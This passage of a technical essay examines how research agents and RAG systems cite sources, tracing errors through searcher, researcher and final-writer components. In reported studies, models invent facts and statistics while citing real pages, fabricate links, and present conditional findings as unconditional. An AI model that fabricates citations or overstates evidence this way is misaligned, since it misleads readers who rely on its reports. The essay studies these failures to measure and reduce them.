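A stricter threshold for links did not fix the inconsistency. When Mody raised the minimum probability that DeBERTa had to assign to a link from 0.3 to 0.8, the share of pieces with a link fell from 48% to 31%, and precision fell from 0.15 to 0.08. If the stricter threshold had removed mainly bad links, the remaining ones should have supported the answers more often, but precision fell by a slightly larger proportion than the share of pieces with a link.

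Cutting the RECOMP summaries further, from 8% of the source's length to 5%, unexpectedly raised precision against the source from 0.12 to 0.17. A likely reason is that a shorter piece contains fewer facts for one sentence to establish.

*RAGScope* (2026) gives another reason to distrust small entailment models. It used RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people had checked, to test methods for spotting unsupported content. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a bad answer as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing scores 0.5. A DeBERTa entailment model that read the three source sentences with the most similar wording scored 0.56, while ROUGE-L, a simple measure of shared word sequences, scored 0.79. Judging separate statements, as Mody did, should be easier than judging whole answers, as *RAGScope* did. But a checker that does little better than chance on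 whole answers needs human validation before anyone relies on it for separate statements, and Mody did not have people check the scores.

### Original words, missing identifiers

The LLMLingua-2 results are the clearest evidence that the tracing method matters. LLMLingua-2 keeps only words from the source, yet its citations scored 0.10 against the source on ASQA, slightly below RECOMP's.

Part of this low score reflects real damage, because deleting words from a sentence can also remove its meaning. Łajewska and colleagues found that compressors which delete text struggle to preserve key details. Precision was only 0.53 even when measured against the text that Qwen read. But the full passages scored 0.51, so the further drop to 0.10 appears only when the program tries to trace the words back to their source.

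Some pieces were so long that this was almost impossible. In a sample of 200 questions, Mody found five pieces without identifiers that were more than 2,048 tokens long. RECOMP's summaries were far shorter, so these must have come from LLMLingua-2. No single sentence in a research paper can establish everything in a text of that length. DeBERTa processed at most 512 tokens at a time, so it could not have processed the whole piece at once.

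When half of the text remained on QASPER, DeBERTa still linked 92% of the LLMLingua-2 pieces to a source. Precision against those sources was 0.14. Many of the links were probably false, so the method failed here by finding too many sources.

LLMLingua-2 keeps words in their original order, so a program could have recorded where each one came from, making the search unnecessary. The score of 0.10 is for LLMLingua-2 without such a record, and a version with one might score close to extracts.

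### A second evaluator

To test whether the gap depended on DeBERTa, Mody rescored 100 questions from each set with TRUE T5-XXL, a much larger entailment model. These are the precision scores for RECOMP:

| Questions | Model that chose the links | Model that judged support | Against summary | Against source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | DeBERTa | DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| ASQA | DeBERTa | TRUE | 0.78 | 0.13 |
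| ASQA | TRUE | TRUE | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| QASPER | DeBERTa | DeBERTa | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| QASPER | DeBERTa | TRUE | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| QASPER | TRUE | TRUE | 0.44 | 0.03 |

The gap therefore appears with more than one model. But TRUE chose links from the same ten candidates and also required one sentence to support the whole piece. If those two rules caused most of the missing links, a better judge would make the same mistakes.

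DeBERTa and TRUE often disagreed about which links were valid. On LLMLingua-2's QASPER text, they agreed on only 50.3% of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about whether a sentence established a piece, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. DeBERTa found a source for 84% of the pieces, while TRUE found one for 38%. LLMLingua-2's precision against the source on these questions was low with either model (0.12 with DeBERTa, 0.02 with TRUE's own links), but that doesn't show that the two models found the same evidence.

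A simpler check would use TRUE to judge whether the five ASQA passages for a question, taken together, support each statement in the answer, without links between sentences. The passages totalled fewer than 800 tokens, well within the 4,096-token input limit that Mody set for TRUE. This check would not show readers where to look, but it would separate statements that the sources don't support from statements whose source the program failed to find. Human judgements of a few hundred statements would be better still.

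So far, the study shows that a high score against summaries is no evidence of a high score against sources, but not that the sources failed to support 88% of the citations.

### Why some unsupported rates are exactly 1.00

Mody also measured the share of unsupported statements in each answer. For RECOMP on ASQA, this share was 0.17 when DeBERTa checked the statements against the summaries and 0.88 when it checked them against the recovered source sentences. The share was 1.00 when the program used only sources that the compressor had recorded.

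RECOMP and LLMLingua-2 both scored 1.00 on both question sets because neither recorded sources in this setup. If a cited piece has no recorded source, the program counts the statement as unsupported without running DeBERTa. An exact copy of the source with its identifiers removed would also score 1.00.

The rule makes sense as a policy, since a law firm might reasonably reject any statement it can't trace, even a true one. But the resulting rate measures how many statements have a record of their source, so it isn't a rate of invented statements. The 0.88 comes from actual checks, although it has the same problems with missing links as the precision score. For extracts, which record their sources, the rate was 0.46 whichever text DeBERTa checked, close to the 0.44 for full passages.

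### The cost of checking against the source

Extracts make answers cheaper to check as well as to write. Mody counted the average number of tokens that Qwen and DeBERTa read for each ASQA question, leaving out the work of shortening the text:

| Text given to Qwen | Tokens to write the answer | Tokens to check it against recorded sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 798 | 371 | 1,169 |
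| Reranked text | 210 | 171 | 381 |
| Extracts | 277 | 112 | 389 |
| Merged extracts | 277 | 118 | 395 |
| RECOMP summaries | 127 | 0 | 127 |
| LLMLingua-2 text | 253 | 0 | 253 |

RECOMP has the lowest token count in the table, zero, only because there were no recorded sources to check. Checking the same answers against the summaries took 84 tokens. The table leaves out the work of recovering links, which can require ten judgements for every piece of a summary.

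In the test with TRUE, checking 800 answers required 6,015 judgements, including the search for links. This took 419 seconds on one NVIDIA B200, a powerful data-centre chip, which suggests roughly half a second per answer. That is short enough for most uses.

Small checkers can run on ordinary processors. In *RAGScope*'s test, the DeBERTa model took 146 milliseconds per example and HHEM, a model for detecting hallucinations, took 223. ROUGE-L, which counts shared words, took less than 4 and was more accurate than either. But it is a poor way to check exact facts, since changing "£2.5 million" to "£2.4 million" alters only one word in a sentence. It could pick out suspicious answers for a stronger model to examine, but it would miss the errors that matter most in the council example.

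A large model can read the whole cited page instead of searching for links. For a report with 100 citations, each to a page of 3,851 tokens (the average in Ross and colleagues' experiment), the model would read about 385,000 tokens, which would cost about $1.16 at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens. That is too much for a free search engine to spend on every answer, but very little for a medical or legal report.

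A system can also find the evidence by running the question again. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a program that searches for a small part of the source that produces the same answer as the whole when given to the model. On seven datasets, this cost about as much as the original query. For the council's minutes, BLIP might return the sentence that leads the model to answer £2.4 million. However, a model that had memorized the amount in training could repeat it after reading an irrelevant sentence, so getting the same answer doesn't prove that the sentence supports it.

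For a fixed collection of documents, a system can do much of the checking before anyone asks a question. In *RAG Deserves an Index*, Wild, Takahashi and Uraki (2026) break documents into short claims and validate the link from each claim to its source once, when they add the document. On 500 transcripts of broadcast interviews, models answered 85.2% of questions correctly using about 2,200 tokens of these claims. The best result with ordinary chunks was 72.5%, using 16,300 tokens. A system that added context to each chunk and reranked the results did about as well as the claims, but at roughly 21 times the cost per question.

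Checking in advance is worthwhile when many people ask about the same documents, such as those in a council's archive. A research agent that opens a web page once and never returns to it gains nothing from preparing the page for later questions, and has to run the check while the user waits.

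## Do errors enter at the summary or later in a research agent?

Checking a cited sentence against its source can show that the source doesn't support it, but not where the error entered. Research agents often pass text through several models before a reader sees it, so the error could come from the summary of a web page or from any later rewrite. In the three systems that researchers have traced most closely, the last model to write introduced most of the faulty sentences. But that count covers only what a report states, so it misses facts that a summary dropped.

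### From searcher to final writer

Many research agents divide the work among components, each a language model with its own instructions. A searcher finds pages and shortens them. A researcher combines the results into notes with citations. A final writer, usually called the orchestrator because it also directs the others, turns the notes into a report. A fact can therefore be rewritten three times, and each later component may see only the previous one's text. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) gives the example of a company's cost of goods sold. If the first component writes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, the later ones have no source to correct it from.

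Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through the three systems that led the open-source ranking on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research agents, in May 2026:

- AI-Q, from Nvidia, has GPT-5.2 as its final writer and the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B as its researcher. Its searcher is Tavily, a commercial service that returns text from three pages and a written answer based on all three.
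- MS-Agent has GPT-5 nano summarise one page at a time. GPT-5 mini writes the notes and drafts the chapters, and GPT-5 edits the final report.
- TrajectoryKit uses one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, at every step.

### Tracing a faulty sentence

The method starts with a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but isn't fully supported by the pages it cites. It compares the sentence with the text that the final writer received. If the writer departed from that text or mishandled its citations, the method attributes the error to the writer. If the writer reproduced its notes correctly, the method repeats the test on the component that wrote those notes. It stops at the first fault, or when it reaches an original page.

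GPT-5 mini makes the judgements for each component in four steps:

1. It copies out the passages in the component's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It sets aside any passage without a citation. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
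4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is insufficient citations.

Suppose that a researcher passes on these invented notes about the flood barriers:

> The council approved £2.4 million for flood barriers (A). The engineer Helen Marsh will lead a safety review (B). Work cannot start until the review is complete.

The final writer could then make each kind of error:

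| Sentence in the final report | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved £2.4 million for flood barriers and a pumping station (A). | Hallucination | The notes don't mention a pumping station. |
| Work cannot start until the safety review is complete (B). | Reliance on uncited input | The notes give no source for this. |
| The council approved £2.4 million for flood barriers. | Uncited output | The writer dropped the citation to A. |
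| The council approved £2.4 million for flood barriers, and Helen Marsh will lead a safety review (A). | Insufficient citations | The review needs a citation to B. |
| The council approved money for flood barriers (A). | No error | The notes support everything in the sentence. |

For a snippet copied from a page, the method checks only whether the whole page supports it. This catches snippets that are misleading out of context.

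To check the method, two graduate students labelled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The method matched the students' labels for 76% of the sentences and their choice of supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. Each step back through the system depends on those passages, so the trace becomes less reliable the further back it goes.

### Error rates of the components

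Before tracing whole reports, Hirsch and colleagues tested each component separately. For each of 20 questions, they took up to ten sentences or snippets per component and judged them only against that component's input.

| System | Component | Model | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets from one page | Tavily | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, answer from three pages | Tavily | 62.0% |
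| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Final writer | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Chapter writer | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Final writer | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
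| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Final writer | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Summaries of a single page were mostly accurate. GPT-5 nano had errors in 0.9% of sentences (1 of 110), but some of these "summaries" may be plain copies because MS-Agent passes on pages shorter than 2,000 characters unchanged. Tavily's answers, which combine three pages, had errors in 62.0% of their sentences.

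Different models wrote the single-document and multi-document summaries, so the gap between 0.9% and 62.0% doesn't only reflect how much harder it is to summarise several documents. TrajectoryKit allows a fairer comparison, because the same model had an error rate of 14.9% on single pages and 50.0% on notes that drew on several. The researcher's task also differs in other ways, but its extra errors can't be due to a weaker model.

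A model's strength seems to affect the kind of errors it makes. AI-Q and MS-Agent both use their strongest model for the final writing step. In AI-Q, hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's errors and 31% of the final writer's. In MS-Agent, they made up 92% of the researcher's errors and none of the final writer's. TrajectoryKit, which uses one model throughout, hallucinated at every stage.

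### Where the errors in final reports began

Many faulty notes never reach the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors that did.

| System | Citation recall of final reports | Errors from the final writer | Errors from earlier components | Share of errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 15.2% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 47.4% | about 11% |
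| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 0% | 95% |

In AI-Q, the final writer had a much lower error rate than the researcher but caused 84.7% of the errors in the finished reports. Most were citation errors. The writer had support for a sentence in its notes but dropped the reference, gave an incomplete one, or used a note that had no source. MS-Agent sometimes cited a note's internal number, which means nothing to a reader. Such errors make a report hard to check but don't make it false.

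The final writer also produced most of the hallucinations in AI-Q. About 60 of its 200 traced errors were hallucinations, compared with about 13 of the researcher's 35. TrajectoryKit's final writer often attached a precise but invented statistic to a real source.

The figure of 84.7% probably overstates the final writer's share, because the method traces each error backward and stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the final writer repeats it without a citation, the method attributes the error to the writer's missing citation and never checks the researcher's note. When Hirsch and colleagues later told AI-Q's final writer to use only cited information, uncited sentences fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, and the researcher's share of all errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The earlier traces may have missed some of the researcher's errors, but the researcher's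 share would also rise if the final writer made fewer errors.

Some errors passed through the whole system. In one case, according to Tavily's answer, the US Space Force had committed to adding tracking data on objects near the Moon to joint databases, but none of the pages Tavily had retrieved mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the final writer kept the claim and the links. In another case, the researcher invented command-line options for a Google cloud service and cited the official documentation. The final writer kept the link but replaced the commands with a vaguer description, which made the invention harder to spot.

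Removing the page summaries would not remove the errors an agent makes when it writes the report. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, where the agents read raw pages, GPT-5 judged that 25 of 100 reports by a GPT-5 agent and 80 of 100 by a Step-3.5-Flash agent contained material with weak or no support in what the agent had retrieved.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, split the runs of six research agents into thirds and linked each error to any earlier one that it built on. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third. This is compatible with Hirsch and colleagues' apparently opposite conclusion about timing, because Zhan and colleagues looked for errors that set off further errors, most of which a reader may never see, while Hirsch and colleagues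 started from sentences in the finished report. Planned steps that rested on an earlier hallucination were rare, at no more than 1.8% of the total for any agent, even though the 100 questions were chosen because they tended to provoke errors.

### Facts that never reach the report

Like citation recall, Hirsch and colleagues' method ignores omissions. If a searcher summarises the minutes as "The council approved money for flood barriers", the missing amount and safety review don't raise the searcher's error rate. Even if every later component is faithful to its input, the resident doesn't learn that the approval was conditional.

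The error rate of 0.9% means that GPT-5 nano's summaries rarely stated anything their pages did not support. It does not measure whether the summaries kept the facts a reader would need. MS-Agent also cuts each page off at 50,000 characters before summarising it, and the error rate does not count facts lost that way. *DRBench Pro* (2026) treats whether claims have support and whether relevant information is missing as separate questions.

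Omissions can also happen at any step. Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages among those each agent had retrieved, then looked at the quarter of groups most relevant to the question. The agents left out 74% of the large groups and 84% of the small ones. Much of this is harmless, since a report doesn't need everything its author has read. But the difference suggests that a fact found in only one or two passages is more likely to be left out than an equally relevant fact that many pages repeat. In the flood-barrier example, ten news reports might give the amount while only the minutes mention the safety review.

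A model can also use evidence without citing it. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), eleven models investigated computer attacks with either full or reduced security logs. The reduced logs left some findings without adequate citations, and in 27% of those cases the model had retrieved the evidence. Each extra handover between agents can also lose information, as repeated compaction can. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that most of the loss in handovers came from summarising summaries, and that writing each summary from the original record removed that loss.

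### Replacing notes with source text

Hirsch and colleagues tested two repairs to AI-Q on all 50 English questions in DeepResearch Bench. The first gave the final writer source snippets instead of the researcher's notes, for the same reasons that generally favour verbatim text. The snippets were also among AI-Q's most reliable material, while the notes were the least reliable. The second added one instruction to the final writer's prompt, not to use information without a citation.

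| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard errors. If the original and snippet runs were independent, the standard error of the difference in recall would be

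$$\sqrt{3.9^2+4.1^2}\approx 5.7$$

The 5.2-point gain could easily be chance, and so could the 5.1-point gain from the instruction. All three versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a more precise estimate, but Hirsch and colleagues do not report one. The 6.5-point rise in precision with snippets is better evidence, with a standard error of about 3.6 points on the same assumption.

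The snippet repair only removed the researcher's notes. The final writer already had the snippets, because AI-Q normally appends them to the notes. The experiment therefore suggests that unreliable notes can do harm even when the writer also has the source text, but it doesn't compare a writer that sees only summaries with one that sees only sources.

The quality score barely changed, which suggests that the notes had contributed little to the reports. However, the score is a broad comparison with a reference report and could miss the loss of a few dates or conditions. If the recall gains are real, the instruction is the better option because it is only one sentence long, though it can't restore anything the searcher left out.

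### More searching, weaker support

Onweller and colleagues found that working links often lead to pages that don't support the claim, but they tested whole systems and did not trace errors to components. Across all 14 models, the share of supported claims ranged from 24% for OSS-120B to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Stronger models did not always do better. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 69%, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 reached 54%.

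They then limited two of the models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, the searches and page visits that an agent makes during a run. These are the shares of claims with support:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

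Support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while at least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models become overloaded as they gather more material.

That is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether summarising contributed, because it didn't compare an agent that read summaries with one that read the full pages. Extra tool calls also change several things at once. An agent that searches more has more pages to keep apart and more claims to make, and the later claims may be harder to support. The test's strict treatment of uncited sentences could also exaggerate the trend, because support would appear to fall if the agent wrote longer passages between citations.

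Broken or invented links are a different failure, and longer searches don't always produce more of them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3 to 13% of the addresses cited by ten models and agents of 2025 had probably never existed. Research agents invented 10.7% of theirs, compared with 4.8% for models that made a single search. But Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's only 3.5%, so the number of steps doesn't fully explain the difference. Giving three models a tool to test their links cut confirmed broken ones to below 1%, so bad links are much easier to fix than citations to real pages that don't support the claim.

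Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested whether showing a model more of each source improves support for its claims. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions from the opening text of each source, with no summary in between, and only the length of that text changed. When the limit rose from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45% to 58%, with most of the gain coming by 800 characters. At every limit, the model cited only about 40% of the papers it should have, mainly because its search had not found the rest.

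### Models from late 2026

Newer models still differ widely in how well they support their reports with evidence. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored nine research systems on 40 tasks. For evidence, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Claude Research with Claude Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. These scores combine the quality of the sources with how well they support the claims, so they aren't percentages of correct citations. The automatic evaluator also agreed with people about which report had better evidence in only 59% of comparisons.

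In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) looked for conclusions stronger than the cited documents allow, such as one that presents a conditional approval as unconditional. For each conclusion in a report, one model collects supporting evidence from all the cited documents, and another collects exceptions, limits and contrary findings. A judge model then rates the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a rating of 3 or more as materially misleading.

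On ResearcherBench, a set of questions about AI research, the share of conclusions that reached that level was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because a person who rated a sample without seeing the judge's scores gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had rated 3 or more.

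Many of these reports cited pages that the model had never opened. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet can copy the source exactly and still leave out an exception that appears three paragraphs later. A test that compared a sentence in the final report only with the snippet would not detect the omission.

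Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write new reports on 61 of the questions. Depending on the version, they gave the models the full text of the documents cited in the original reports, an instruction to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions rated 3 or more.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
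| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and the instruction | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and the instruction | 12% | 25% |

The two changes together did much more than either did alone. AI-Q's final writer may have needed only an instruction because it already had the citations and was dropping them. A model can't restore a qualification it hasn't read, and these results suggest that it often leaves out one it has read unless asked to include it.

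The model doesn't necessarily need every page in full. In another test, Luna and Sonnet revised their original reports using either the complete cited documents or only the evidence that the scoring method had collected for and against each conclusion. On a separate set of expert criteria, the complete documents raised Luna's score by 4.1 points and Sonnet's by 9.7. The collected evidence raised them by 4.4 and 12.0, with about a tenth as much text for Luna and a fifth for Sonnet. However, only the final writer had less to read, because other models had to read the full documents to find that evidence. Those models also had the draft conclusions, so they could search for exceptions to them. A searcher that summarises a page at the start of a run can't do this because there are no draft conclusions yet.
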